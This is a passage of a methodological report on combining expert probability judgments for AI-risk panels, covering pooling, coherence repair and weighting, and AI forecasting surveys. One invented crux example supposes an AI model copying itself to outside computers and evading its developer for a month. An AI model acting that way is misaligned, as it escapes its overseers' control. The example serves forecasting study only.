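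The reader wrongly assumes that the steps are independent in the panel's averages because each member treats them as independent. The member who is optimistic about one step is also optimistic about the other, and averaging each step separately loses that connection. With five such steps, the average of the members' probabilities for the whole attack is about 30%, while the product of the averages for each step is about 3%. Multiplying the averages can also give too high a figure. If one member had said 90% and 10% for the two steps, and the other 10% and 90%, both would give the whole attack 9%, but the product of the averages would still be 25%.

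This matters for models like Murray and colleagues' chain of attack steps. If the panel wants the members' average probability for the whole attack, the organisers should multiply each member's step probabilities together, then average the results. Averaging each step across members first might make sense if each member knew about only one step, but the report should then say that the organisers did this.

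### Geometric pooling

The main alternative to averaging is *geometric pooling*. For each possible world, the organisers multiply the members' probabilities and take the square root for two members, the cube root for three, and so on. They then rescale the results to add up to 100%. If one member gives A 90% and another gives it 50%, the pooled probability is 75%, whereas averaging gives 70%.

The rescaling makes the result coherent. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, mentions another advantage of geometric pooling, which is that the result is the same whether the members update on new evidence before or after the organisers combine their answers. Ordinary averaging usually lacks this property. It also usually fails to preserve independence, which is why the two-step attack came out at 41%. Geometric pooling over the four possible worlds gives 25%.

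Geometric pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities together, so if one of 30 experts gives an AI catastrophe a 0% chance, the panel's probability is also 0%. The result can also depend on which overlapping questions the form includes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, two coherent experts judge whether the next flu pandemic will come in 2019, in 2020 or in neither year. Pooling these three options gives a 74.3% chance of 2019 or 2020. If the experts also answer "2019 or 2020" as a separate question, and the organisers choose the coherent probabilities closest to the experts' answers to all four questions, using the distance measure that matches geometric pooling, the chance is 72.8%. Averaging gives 70% in both cases.

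### Repairing answers with the smallest possible change

When a member's answers are incoherent, the organisers can look for the closest coherent answers. The usual measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, moving from 50% and 60% to 45% and 55% changes each answer by 0.05, so the distance is about 0.07. The distance to the closest coherent answers also measures how incoherent the original answers were, and it is zero if they were coherent.

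When exactly one of the options must be true, this repair spreads the surplus or shortfall evenly across them, unless that would push an answer below zero. In Petra's case, P and Q can both be true, but her answers for them are too high to fit her answer for "both". The smallest repair moves all three answers by 3.3 points, to 76.7% for P, 66.7% for Q and 43.3% for "both", a distance of about 0.06.

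The repaired answers give zero probability to P and Q both being false, so they imply that Petra is certain the model has at least one of the two problems, which she probably isn't. The calculation stops at the first coherent set of answers it reaches, and that set often gives some possibility a probability of zero. If the organisers can still contact her, they will get a better result by asking which answer she wants to change.

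Osherson and Vardi extended this idea to whole panels in 2006. Their *coherent approximation principle* is to choose the coherent set of probabilities that requires the smallest total squared change to everyone's answers. Members don't have to be coherent or answer the same questions. For Alice, Bob and Chris, this method keeps p at 67.5% and moves q and "both" to 15% each.

The method was too slow for large surveys, so Predd and colleagues split the problem into small groups of closely related statements, repaired each group in turn and repeated the process. They tested this on five sets of forecasts about shares, the economy, basketball games, and local house prices and pollution. The forecasters were students, basketball fans and homeowners. In each set, 17 to 47 people each judged 34 statements. Repairing the largest set took about ten seconds, compared with several hours using the earlier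 method.

| Average Brier score per statement (lower is better) | Shares | Economy | First game | Second game | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
| Each person repaired separately | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Plain averages | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Whole group combined and repaired | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

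Repairing each person's answers, which the theorem guarantees will reduce the error, reduced it by 9% to 19%. Combining and repairing the whole group's answers beat plain averaging in all five sets, by 3% to 14%. But the combined answers did worse than the separately repaired ones in four of the five sets on another measure, the gap between the average probability given to true statements and the average given to false ones.

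As with ratings, publishing only the repaired result hides the contradiction. A report that gives A 45% and "not A" 55% could be based on someone who answered 45% and 55%, 50% and 60%, or 90% and 100%. The distances between these original answers and the repaired ones are 0, 0.07 and 0.64, and someone who gave the last pair probably misread the question. Organisers who publish repaired probabilities should also publish the original averages, the distances and the statements that conflicted.

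The distance can understate contradictions between small probabilities. If someone gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 2% chance and one by 2035 a 1% chance, the nearest coherent answers are 1.5% for both, and the distance is only 0.007. That is a tenth of the distance for 50% and 60%, even though the first answer is twice the highest value the second allows. Hess and Levine discuss logarithmic measures, which give the same gap more weight when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. For rare disasters, organisers should at least also report the ratio between the conflicting answers. Distances also tend to grow with the number of linked statements, so they can't be compared directly across questionnaires.

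### Whether to repair first or combine first

Organisers can make each member's answers coherent and then combine them, combine the answers first and then make the result coherent, or do both at once by finding the coherent answers closest to the whole panel's. Pettigrew worked out when these procedures agree. In his example, Amira gives a flu pandemic in 2019 a 50% chance and no pandemic 10%, while Benito gives a pandemic 20% and no pandemic 60%. Amira's answers get 40% of the weight and Benito's get 60%. The table shows the resulting chance of a pandemic.

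| Repair method | Way of combining | Repair first | Combine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount to each answer | Averaging | 46% | 46% |
| Multiply each answer by the same factor | Averaging | 48% | 44% |
| Multiply each answer by the same factor | Geometric pooling | 50% | 50% |
| Add the same amount to each answer | Geometric pooling | 46% | 50% |

Adding the same amount to each answer gives the nearest coherent answers by squared distance, and multiplying each by the same factor gives the nearest by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a logarithmic measure from information theory. Correcting the answers before or after combining them gives the same result if squared distance is paired with averaging, or Kullback-Leibler with geometric pooling. Correcting and combining in one step also gives that result, but with Kullback-Leibler the divergence must be measured from the coherent answers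 to the members' answers.

Pettigrew argues that agreement between the procedures is valuable because, if they disagree and nobody has a good reason to prefer one, nobody can justify acting on any one result. He also considers the reply that the cause of the incoherence might determine which order to use, but he finds the version he discusses weak.

His result for averaging does not always hold, because it relies on adding the same amount to every answer, which can produce negative probabilities when there are three or more options. If one member gives three options 90%, 60% and 0%, the total is 50 points too high, and subtracting a third of the excess from each would leave the last option at about −17%. The repair has to stop at zero instead, which gives 65%, 35% and 0%. If a second member is certain of the third option, repairing before averaging gives that option 50%, while averaging before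 repairing gives it about 42%.

The order can also matter if the members' answers break a limit rather than a sum. Samir gives P 40%, Q 40% and "both" 20%, which is coherent. Averaging his answers with Petra's gives 60%, 55% and 30%, which is also coherent, so averaging first leaves nothing to repair. Repairing Petra's answers first gives averages of 58%, 53% and 32%. The difference is small, but if the organisers average first and measure only the result, they will report a distance of zero and miss Petra's contradiction. They should measure each member's distance before combining any answers, whichever order they choose.

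### Giving coherent members more weight

The organisers have to calculate these distances anyway, so they could also use them to decide whose answers count most. This requires only two or more linked questions, whereas weighting members by their results on test questions requires questions with known answers.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, tried this on nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. They set the weights using two measures of a person's likely credibility, and the weighted results were significantly more accurate than those from unweighted repair.

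*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) added extra questions to measure coherence. In the general-knowledge experiments, 58 psychology students judged four linked statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. One group saw the four statements together, and the other saw them far apart. Adjusting the answers to make them coherent, and giving more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent, improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

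Part of that gain came from the repair. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data to isolate the effect of the weights. They repaired everyone's answers first, then compared weighted averages with equally weighted ones. They drew simulated groups of up to 100 from the original participants, sometimes picking the same person more than once. At best, the weights reduced the average error by a further 21.4%.

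When the linked statements were far apart, weighting was more accurate than equal averaging in more than 82% of simulated pairs, and in every simulated group once the groups had 11 members. When the statements were together, weighting was more accurate in more than 59% of pairs, and in every group once the groups had 27 members. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first ten members.

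Collins and colleagues explain why separating the questions helps. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give coherent answers without trying, because the truth is coherent. Someone who is guessing is unlikely to remember a number they gave 60 questions earlier. If the statements are side by side, anyone who notices the logic can make their answers fit without knowing anything about the moon landing. Organisers therefore face a trade-off, because putting linked statements together helps members give considered answers but makes coherence a poorer sign of knowledge.

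Some people's answers are coherent only by accident. Answering 50% to both A and "not A" passes the test, but many people say 50% when they mean "I have no idea". Karvetski and colleagues call this the "fifty-fifty blip". Asking about two options that can't both be true, and then about "one or the other", catches most such answers, because someone who gives each option 50% should give "one or the other" 100%. Answers of 50% to all three questions are about 0.29 away from the nearest coherent set.

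Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two fictional species of turtle from statistics about their genes. Weighting people's estimates by coherence reduced the average error by up to 38%. But four people had answered 50% to every question, which happened to be coherent. Under the heaviest weighting, groups of 100 were sometimes less accurate than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four, whose answers then received a great deal of weight.

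The results depend on how quickly the weights fall as the distance grows. Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, weighted people by their coherence rank, so the second most coherent person counted half as much as the first. Collins and colleagues generally prefer an exponential formula, in which a member's weight is e^(−β × distance) and the organisers choose β. In a panel of five with distances of 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, the most coherent member gets 34% of the total weight if β is 10, and 99% if β is 100.

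Coherence weights don't always help. Fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a fictional detainee belonged to each of four tribes, based on the size of each tribe and 12 clues. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% for the half who used a standard technique for comparing hypotheses and 154% for the other half. Repairing the answers reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging the repaired answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Weighting by coherence did slightly worse than equal weights. All the analysts had the same information, so coherence couldn't identify who knew more, and the repair may already have captured most of the benefit.

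### Whether coherence goes with accuracy

Some psychologists doubt that incoherence does much harm. Latest Thinking's *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?* summarises a review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig that looked for evidence that incoherent decisions have bad consequences. A typical example of incoherence is a patient who reacts differently to a 90% success rate than to a 10% failure rate. Gigerenzer concluded that the evidence didn't support the usual assumption that incoherence is harmful, and that definitions of rationality should take more account of context.

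Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, surveyed economists about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Economists with consistent beliefs were no more accurate than the others. The men's beliefs about the pros and cons of the test didn't explain whether they had taken it. Berg and colleagues suggest that consistency may matter relatively little in important decisions that reward accuracy.

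Several studies by George Wright and others between 1987 and 1994 also found no consistent relationship between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues reply that these studies were too small to detect one reliably. They also object that the studies' measure of coherence let errors in opposite directions cancel out, so someone whose probabilities added up to 120% on one question and 80% on the next could look coherent. The measure of accuracy didn't let errors cancel. More recent studies have found a relationship, and the best forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament were more coherent than the rest.

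The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) discusses the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's claim that conclusions about people's competence depend on whether researchers test answers for consistency with one another or for accuracy. For example, someone who gives a true statement 90% and its negation 20% is incoherent, but much closer to the truth than someone who coherently gives them 10% and 90%. This is compatible with the accuracy theorem, which guarantees only that the first person would do slightly better with 85% and 15%.

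Incoherence in a panel's probabilities may cause harm even if incoherence in an individual's beliefs does not. A patient with conflicting beliefs makes one decision and may use only one of them. But a government that receives a panel's report may base one policy on the 10% probability of misuse and another on the 90% probability of "misuse or loss of control".

Coherence weighting, however, depends on more coherent people tending to be more accurate, and the evidence for this is weakest on the kind of question that AI panels face. Some people knew the answers to the moon-landing questions, and anyone who applied the rules of probability correctly could calculate the answers in the turtle experiments. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035, and no formula gives the answer. The election study is closer because it involved real forecasts, but voters settled those questions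 within months. Collins and colleagues also found that people's coherence on other general-knowledge questions did little to predict their accuracy on a given one, so someone's coherence on chip exports may reveal little about their judgment of bioweapons.

The organisers of an AI strategy panel should therefore weight members equally for the main result and show a coherence-weighted version beside it. If the two results are close, the choice of weights hardly matters. If they differ a lot, the organisers should find out which members account for the difference and ask them about their conflicting answers.

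## What forecasting tournaments and surveys show about consistency on AI questions

Researchers have collected thousands of judgments about AI, mostly from groups much larger than ten. These judgments include several conflicts between linked answers, and in some cases we can tell whether the respondents or the wording of the questions caused them.

### A tournament in which few people changed their minds

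In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

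Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-term threats from AI. They also report that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite months of discussion and rewards for persuading people.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

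| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

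According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

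Tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. So although the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the tournament gives little reason to discount their low estimates of AI risk. More questions will have answers in 2030, but until then organisers can't use these results to decide which camp's long-term estimates should count for more.

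### Looking for questions that would move both sides

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) covers a follow-up project much closer in size to an expert panel. In spring 2023, the project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A simple average would be about 10%, which matches neither group's view.

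The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. In an invented example, Tessa is worried, Uri is sceptical, and their crux is whether an AI model will copy itself to outside computers and evade its developer for a month.

| | Tessa | Uri |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 40% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it is yes | 32% | 1% |
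| Risk of catastrophe if it is no | 12% | 0.07% |
| *Risk of catastrophe overall* | 20% | 0.12% |
| *Average change once the answer is known* | 9.6 points | 0.09 points |

This question is a good crux for Tessa, because the answer would change her estimate by about ten percentage points on average. It would barely change Uri's estimate in percentage points, although a yes would make his estimate eight times as high.

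Cruxes also provide a consistency check. A member's overall estimate has to equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer. Suppose Tessa had said that a yes would raise her estimate from 20% to 32% and a no would leave it at 20%. She would have contradicted herself, because if one answer would make her more worried, the other has to make her less worried.

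The Forecasting Research Institute's public data package, *adversarial-collab*, contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, which keeps individual responses intact without naming anyone.

Some apparent disagreement about AI depends on the time horizon. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics think there is a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. If a panel member gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century but agrees that AI is a serious threat to humanity's future, the organisers should check which period the member had in mind before calling the answers contradictory.

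### A panel that answers linked questions every month

The institute's newer project surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) introduced the project and reported results from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

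In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from its first survey, nine months earlier, which asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but about a quarter of participants moved by more than a full level, 15% upwards and 11% downwards. Organisers who ask linked questions months apart may therefore mistake a change of mind for a contradiction.

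The same survey asked for the probability that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the likely date if they do. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median date of 2050. The date applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, so anyone who gave exactly these answers would think the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, rather than the 50% that the median date alone might suggest.

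The next survey asked about two linked dangers, a catastrophe caused by AI and a catastrophe from any cause. Either would have to kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these probabilities for the AI catastrophe:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
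| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These questions allow at least two checks on each member. The member's probabilities must not fall as the deadline moves later, and their probability of an AI catastrophe must not exceed their probability of a catastrophe from any cause.

The institute also divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same expert's probability of any catastrophe. For catastrophes by 2100 under rapid progress, the median share was 67%. Dividing the two published medians, 10% and 15%, gives the same figure here, but the two methods can give different results. Suppose three members give 2% and 15%, 10% and 12%, and 12% and 40%. The medians are again 10% and 15%, but the members' shares are 13%, 83% and 30%, so the median share is 30%. Calculating individual shares also makes it possible to spot anyone whose share is above 100%.

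Written reasons can matter as much as linked numbers. In an earlier survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's date. The institute's summary called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of those who gave early dates also thought the milestone wouldn't mean much, because the benchmark favours questions with plenty of data and gives AI systems many attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument. Still, a person can consistently believe that AI will win this test soon and that it won't really be the better forecaster, and someone who saw only the dates would miss the second belief.

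### Asking one question and reporting another

For one question in the panel's first survey, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030. In the original version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the probability that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

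Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem. The blogger titotal then explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In an example adapted from that post, a panel member thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The member expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't.

| Question | The member's answer |
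|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 23% |
| What share will choose "rapid", averaging over both cases? | 36% |
| What share will choose "rapid" in the more likely case? | 20% |

The survey's scoring rule penalised squared errors, so this member's best answer would have been 36%. It is just as hard to infer a member's own belief from the share they predicted. Someone who predicted a 23% share would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance if they had the same view of the panel as this member, but a 23% chance if they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct.

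We also don't know whether everyone answered the question as written. The full text was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios. One superforecaster later admitted misreading it, and others probably did too.

The institute corrected the wording in three places. The paper now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. At least one online copy still has the old sentence.

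The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that even an expert who would call progress "rapid" whatever happened can provide useful information by predicting what colleagues will say. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error doesn't undermine the rest of the report, but replied that a single question can't separate a member's view of AI from their view of the panel. A prediction that half the panel will choose "rapid" could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

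The suggested remedy is to ask forecasters three separate questions: how likely each scenario is, which scenario the panel will choose most often, and how many members will choose the right one. The first question records what forecasters believe about AI, and they can earn scores on the other two.

In the 2026 AGI question, experts gave the probability that the panel would later agree that AGI existed. But the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the result as most experts expecting AGI before 2100. These are different events, since AGI could exist while most of the panel denied it.

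### Separating what AI will do from what follows

Combining a panel member's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress requires the probability that member assigns to each scenario, which vote shares don't provide. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for these probabilities. Respondents also forecast economic growth and other outcomes, first overall and then for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

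This design shows whether two people disagree about AI or about its effects. Here is a simplified example with two invented economists.

| | Vera | Wen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 20% | 40% |
| Annual growth if progress is rapid | 6% | 3% |
| Annual growth otherwise | 2% | 2% |
| *Expected growth overall* | 2.8% | 2.4% |

Vera's and Wen's forecasts of overall growth differ by only 0.4 points because their two disagreements partly cancel out. If both gave rapid progress a 30% chance but kept their own views of its effects, Vera would expect 3.2% growth and Wen 2.3%, a gap of 0.9 points. If they instead agreed that rapid progress would bring 4.5% growth but kept their own probabilities, Wen's forecast would be 0.5 points higher than Vera's. Asking only for overall growth would hide both disagreements.

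Karger and colleagues found something similar in real data. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together and near historical trends, but their forecasts for a rapid-progress world varied much more. The experts disagreed about long-term outcomes mostly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Views also differed more within each professional group than between groups, so inviting one economist and one AI developer doesn't guarantee a range of views.

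The study also covered policy, a third possible source of disagreement. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers for AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income, and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public supported both retraining and the broader measures. Two people can agree on how fast AI will advance and how it will affect jobs, yet want different policies because they value different things.

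A release panel could use the same layers, asking first how capable the model is, then how much harm would follow if it were that capable, and then how much risk of harm is acceptable. Asking for an overall forecast as well provides another check. Vera's overall growth forecast, for example, has to lie between 2% and 6%, whatever weights she gives the two worlds.

### When different people answer the two questions

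The best-known apparent contradiction in AI forecasting comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Since an occupation seems to consist of tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first. The respondents' combined forecasts put it decades later, as in two previous surveys.

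| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by fitting a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaging all the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not medians of the respondents' answers.

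The gap probably came from the questions and doesn't show that any researcher was inconsistent. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers randomly assigned some participants the question about tasks and others the one about occupations, so the two groups should have held similar views.

Grace and colleagues don't know which feature of the questions caused the difference in answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have imagined employers replacing everyone, although the question asked only what would be feasible.

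The form of the answer affected researchers' forecasts of when machines would have an even chance of doing every task. The combined forecast was 17 years among those who named a year and 34 years among those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

The data contained clear signs that some participants contradicted themselves, but these don't appear in the headline results. In all, 196 participants gave at least one milestone a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. The organisers treated these answers as errors and removed them. Seven of the 196 also gave probabilities that added up to 100% across the dates, so they may have thought they had to divide 100% among the periods. Removing such answers is reasonable when estimating a date, but a panel looking for contradictions should count them first.

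The survey's questions about extinction produced another odd result.

| What might cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the second row shouldn't be higher than the first. But each person saw only one version. The doubled median exaggerates the difference, because respondents tend to choose round numbers. Just over half of those who saw the version about control gave 10% or more. For each of the other two versions, a little under half did, so the medians were 5%.

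The means differ by only 3.2 points. Given how widely the answers varied, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the wording probably had an effect. Mentioning loss of control may have reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

In *FAQ*, Grace, who led the survey, defends giving respondents different wordings of a question because this shows whether the result depends on the wording. It also allows some inferences about the whole population. For example, if the median researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, the median for all time should be at least 5%.

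Almost every respondent answered one of the three extinction questions above and a separate question that asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-term effects of machines that can do every task. The average for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, but the average across the three extinction questions was about 17%. At least 2,563 people answered both types of question, so different samples can't explain much of this gap.

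If all the respondents had been coherent and had considered extinction and permanent disempowerment extremely bad, the 9% should have been at least as high as the 17%. The question behind the 9% also assumed that such machines would exist, which should make disaster more likely. Perhaps some respondents thought disempowerment would be bad but not extremely bad. Others may have contradicted themselves, or found it hard to divide 100% among five outcomes. The anonymised responses are public, so someone could count the conflicting pairs of answers, though only the respondents could explain them.

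### When the same people answer both

A smaller survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), did collect explanations. Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

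The mean answers were about 30% and 40%, which seems natural because better research would prevent some but not all cases where AI fails to follow people's intentions. But Bensinger also plotted each person's pair of answers and published their comments, which show why some people gave pairs that look odd.

| Too little research | AI not doing what people intended | The respondent's reason |
|---|---|---|
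| 10% | 5% | A huge research effort might also prevent failures of coordination |
| 73% | 70% | Some AI dangers other than misalignment have technical solutions |
| 20% | 90% | Research is necessary but far from sufficient |
| 48% | 56% | The second answer would be 38% on a literal reading, because the people deploying AI may have bad intentions |

An automatic check that required the first answer to be no higher than the second would have wrongly flagged the first two people as inconsistent. The fourth person would have passed, but would have failed if they had read the question literally. Another respondent answered 10% and 50%, then explained that the second figure would be about 15% on a narrower reading. That difference of about 35 percentage points is larger than the gap between the survey's two averages.

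Bensinger's method suits a small panel better than random assignment. In the 2023 survey, random assignment could detect a three-point effect because hundreds of people answered each version. If the organisers of a ten-person panel gave each wording to five members, and the answers varied as widely as the researchers' did, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 15 points between the two averages. The organisers would learn much more by asking all ten members both questions and the reasons for their answers.

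### Whether consistent forecasters are better forecasters

Organisers want a quick way to recognise good judgment, since many questions about AI won't have answers for years. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways of identifying skilled forecasters in such cases and sort the methods into five families. Some rely on past accuracy, while others compare a person's answers with those of other forecasters.

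The evidence for using consistency, such as the geopolitical tournament and the weighting experiments mentioned earlier, comes mainly from outside AI. The published findings on the persuasion tournament compare accuracy with expertise and with views on long-term risk, so they don't establish whether consistent participants did better on AI. Short-term accuracy wasn't associated with any particular view of long-term risk, but that doesn't answer the question either, because both worried people and sceptics can be consistent.

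The longitudinal panel could eventually provide a direct test, because its members answer linked questions and some of their forecasts can soon be checked against outcomes. For example, in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Researchers could check whether the members whose forecasts were closest on such questions also gave more coherent answers to other questions.

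A positive result would still be hard to apply to ten people judging strategy. In a group that small, the correlation between coherence and accuracy would have to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the panel probably couldn't confirm the pattern among its own members. Accuracy is also harder to measure for strategy. A forecast of an AI model's benchmark score can eventually be checked, but a judgment about whether a government should pause development may never be, because no one can observe what would have happened under the other choice.

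The findings about wording apply better to a small panel. Thousands of researchers who knew the field well gave dates decades apart depending on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations, and the institute's own staff confused a share of votes with a probability. Grace and colleagues cite an even larger effect in a study of college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events. Ten experts may be more careful, but their organisers should assume that wording can change the answers more than the experts' real disagreements do.

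## Running Delphi rounds and structured elicitation so that contradictions survive

The repeated rounds of a Delphi study give panel members a chance to notice and fix their own contradictions. The rounds can also create new ones, because a member who moves each answer separately towards the rest of the panel may end up with answers that contradict each other.

### From one round to the next

RAND developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agreed. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes the usual procedure, in which a small team writes a questionnaire, sends it to a larger group, summarises the replies and writes a new questionnaire based on them.

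The study of 24 AI risks by Saeri and colleagues followed this pattern. In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add reasons. In October, they saw histograms of everyone's ratings, their colleagues' anonymous comments and a summary of those comments, and could revise their answers. They repeated this step in November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. To save them time, the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers, so an unchanged answer could mean that the expert had reconsidered it and stood by it, or had skipped it.

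Anonymity should make it easier to correct a mistake. Murray Turoff points out that committee members are often unwilling to abandon a position they have taken in public, and find it hard to contradict someone senior.

### How feedback can make consistent members inconsistent

Organisers often show members the median answer to each statement. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla give probabilities to P (the model has crossed a capability threshold), Q (its safeguards are inadequate) and "P and Q are both true". After seeing the medians, each moves halfway towards them on every statement.

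| | P | Q | Both | Lowest coherent answer for "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, round one | 90% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Ben, round one | 90% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Carla, round one | 10% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
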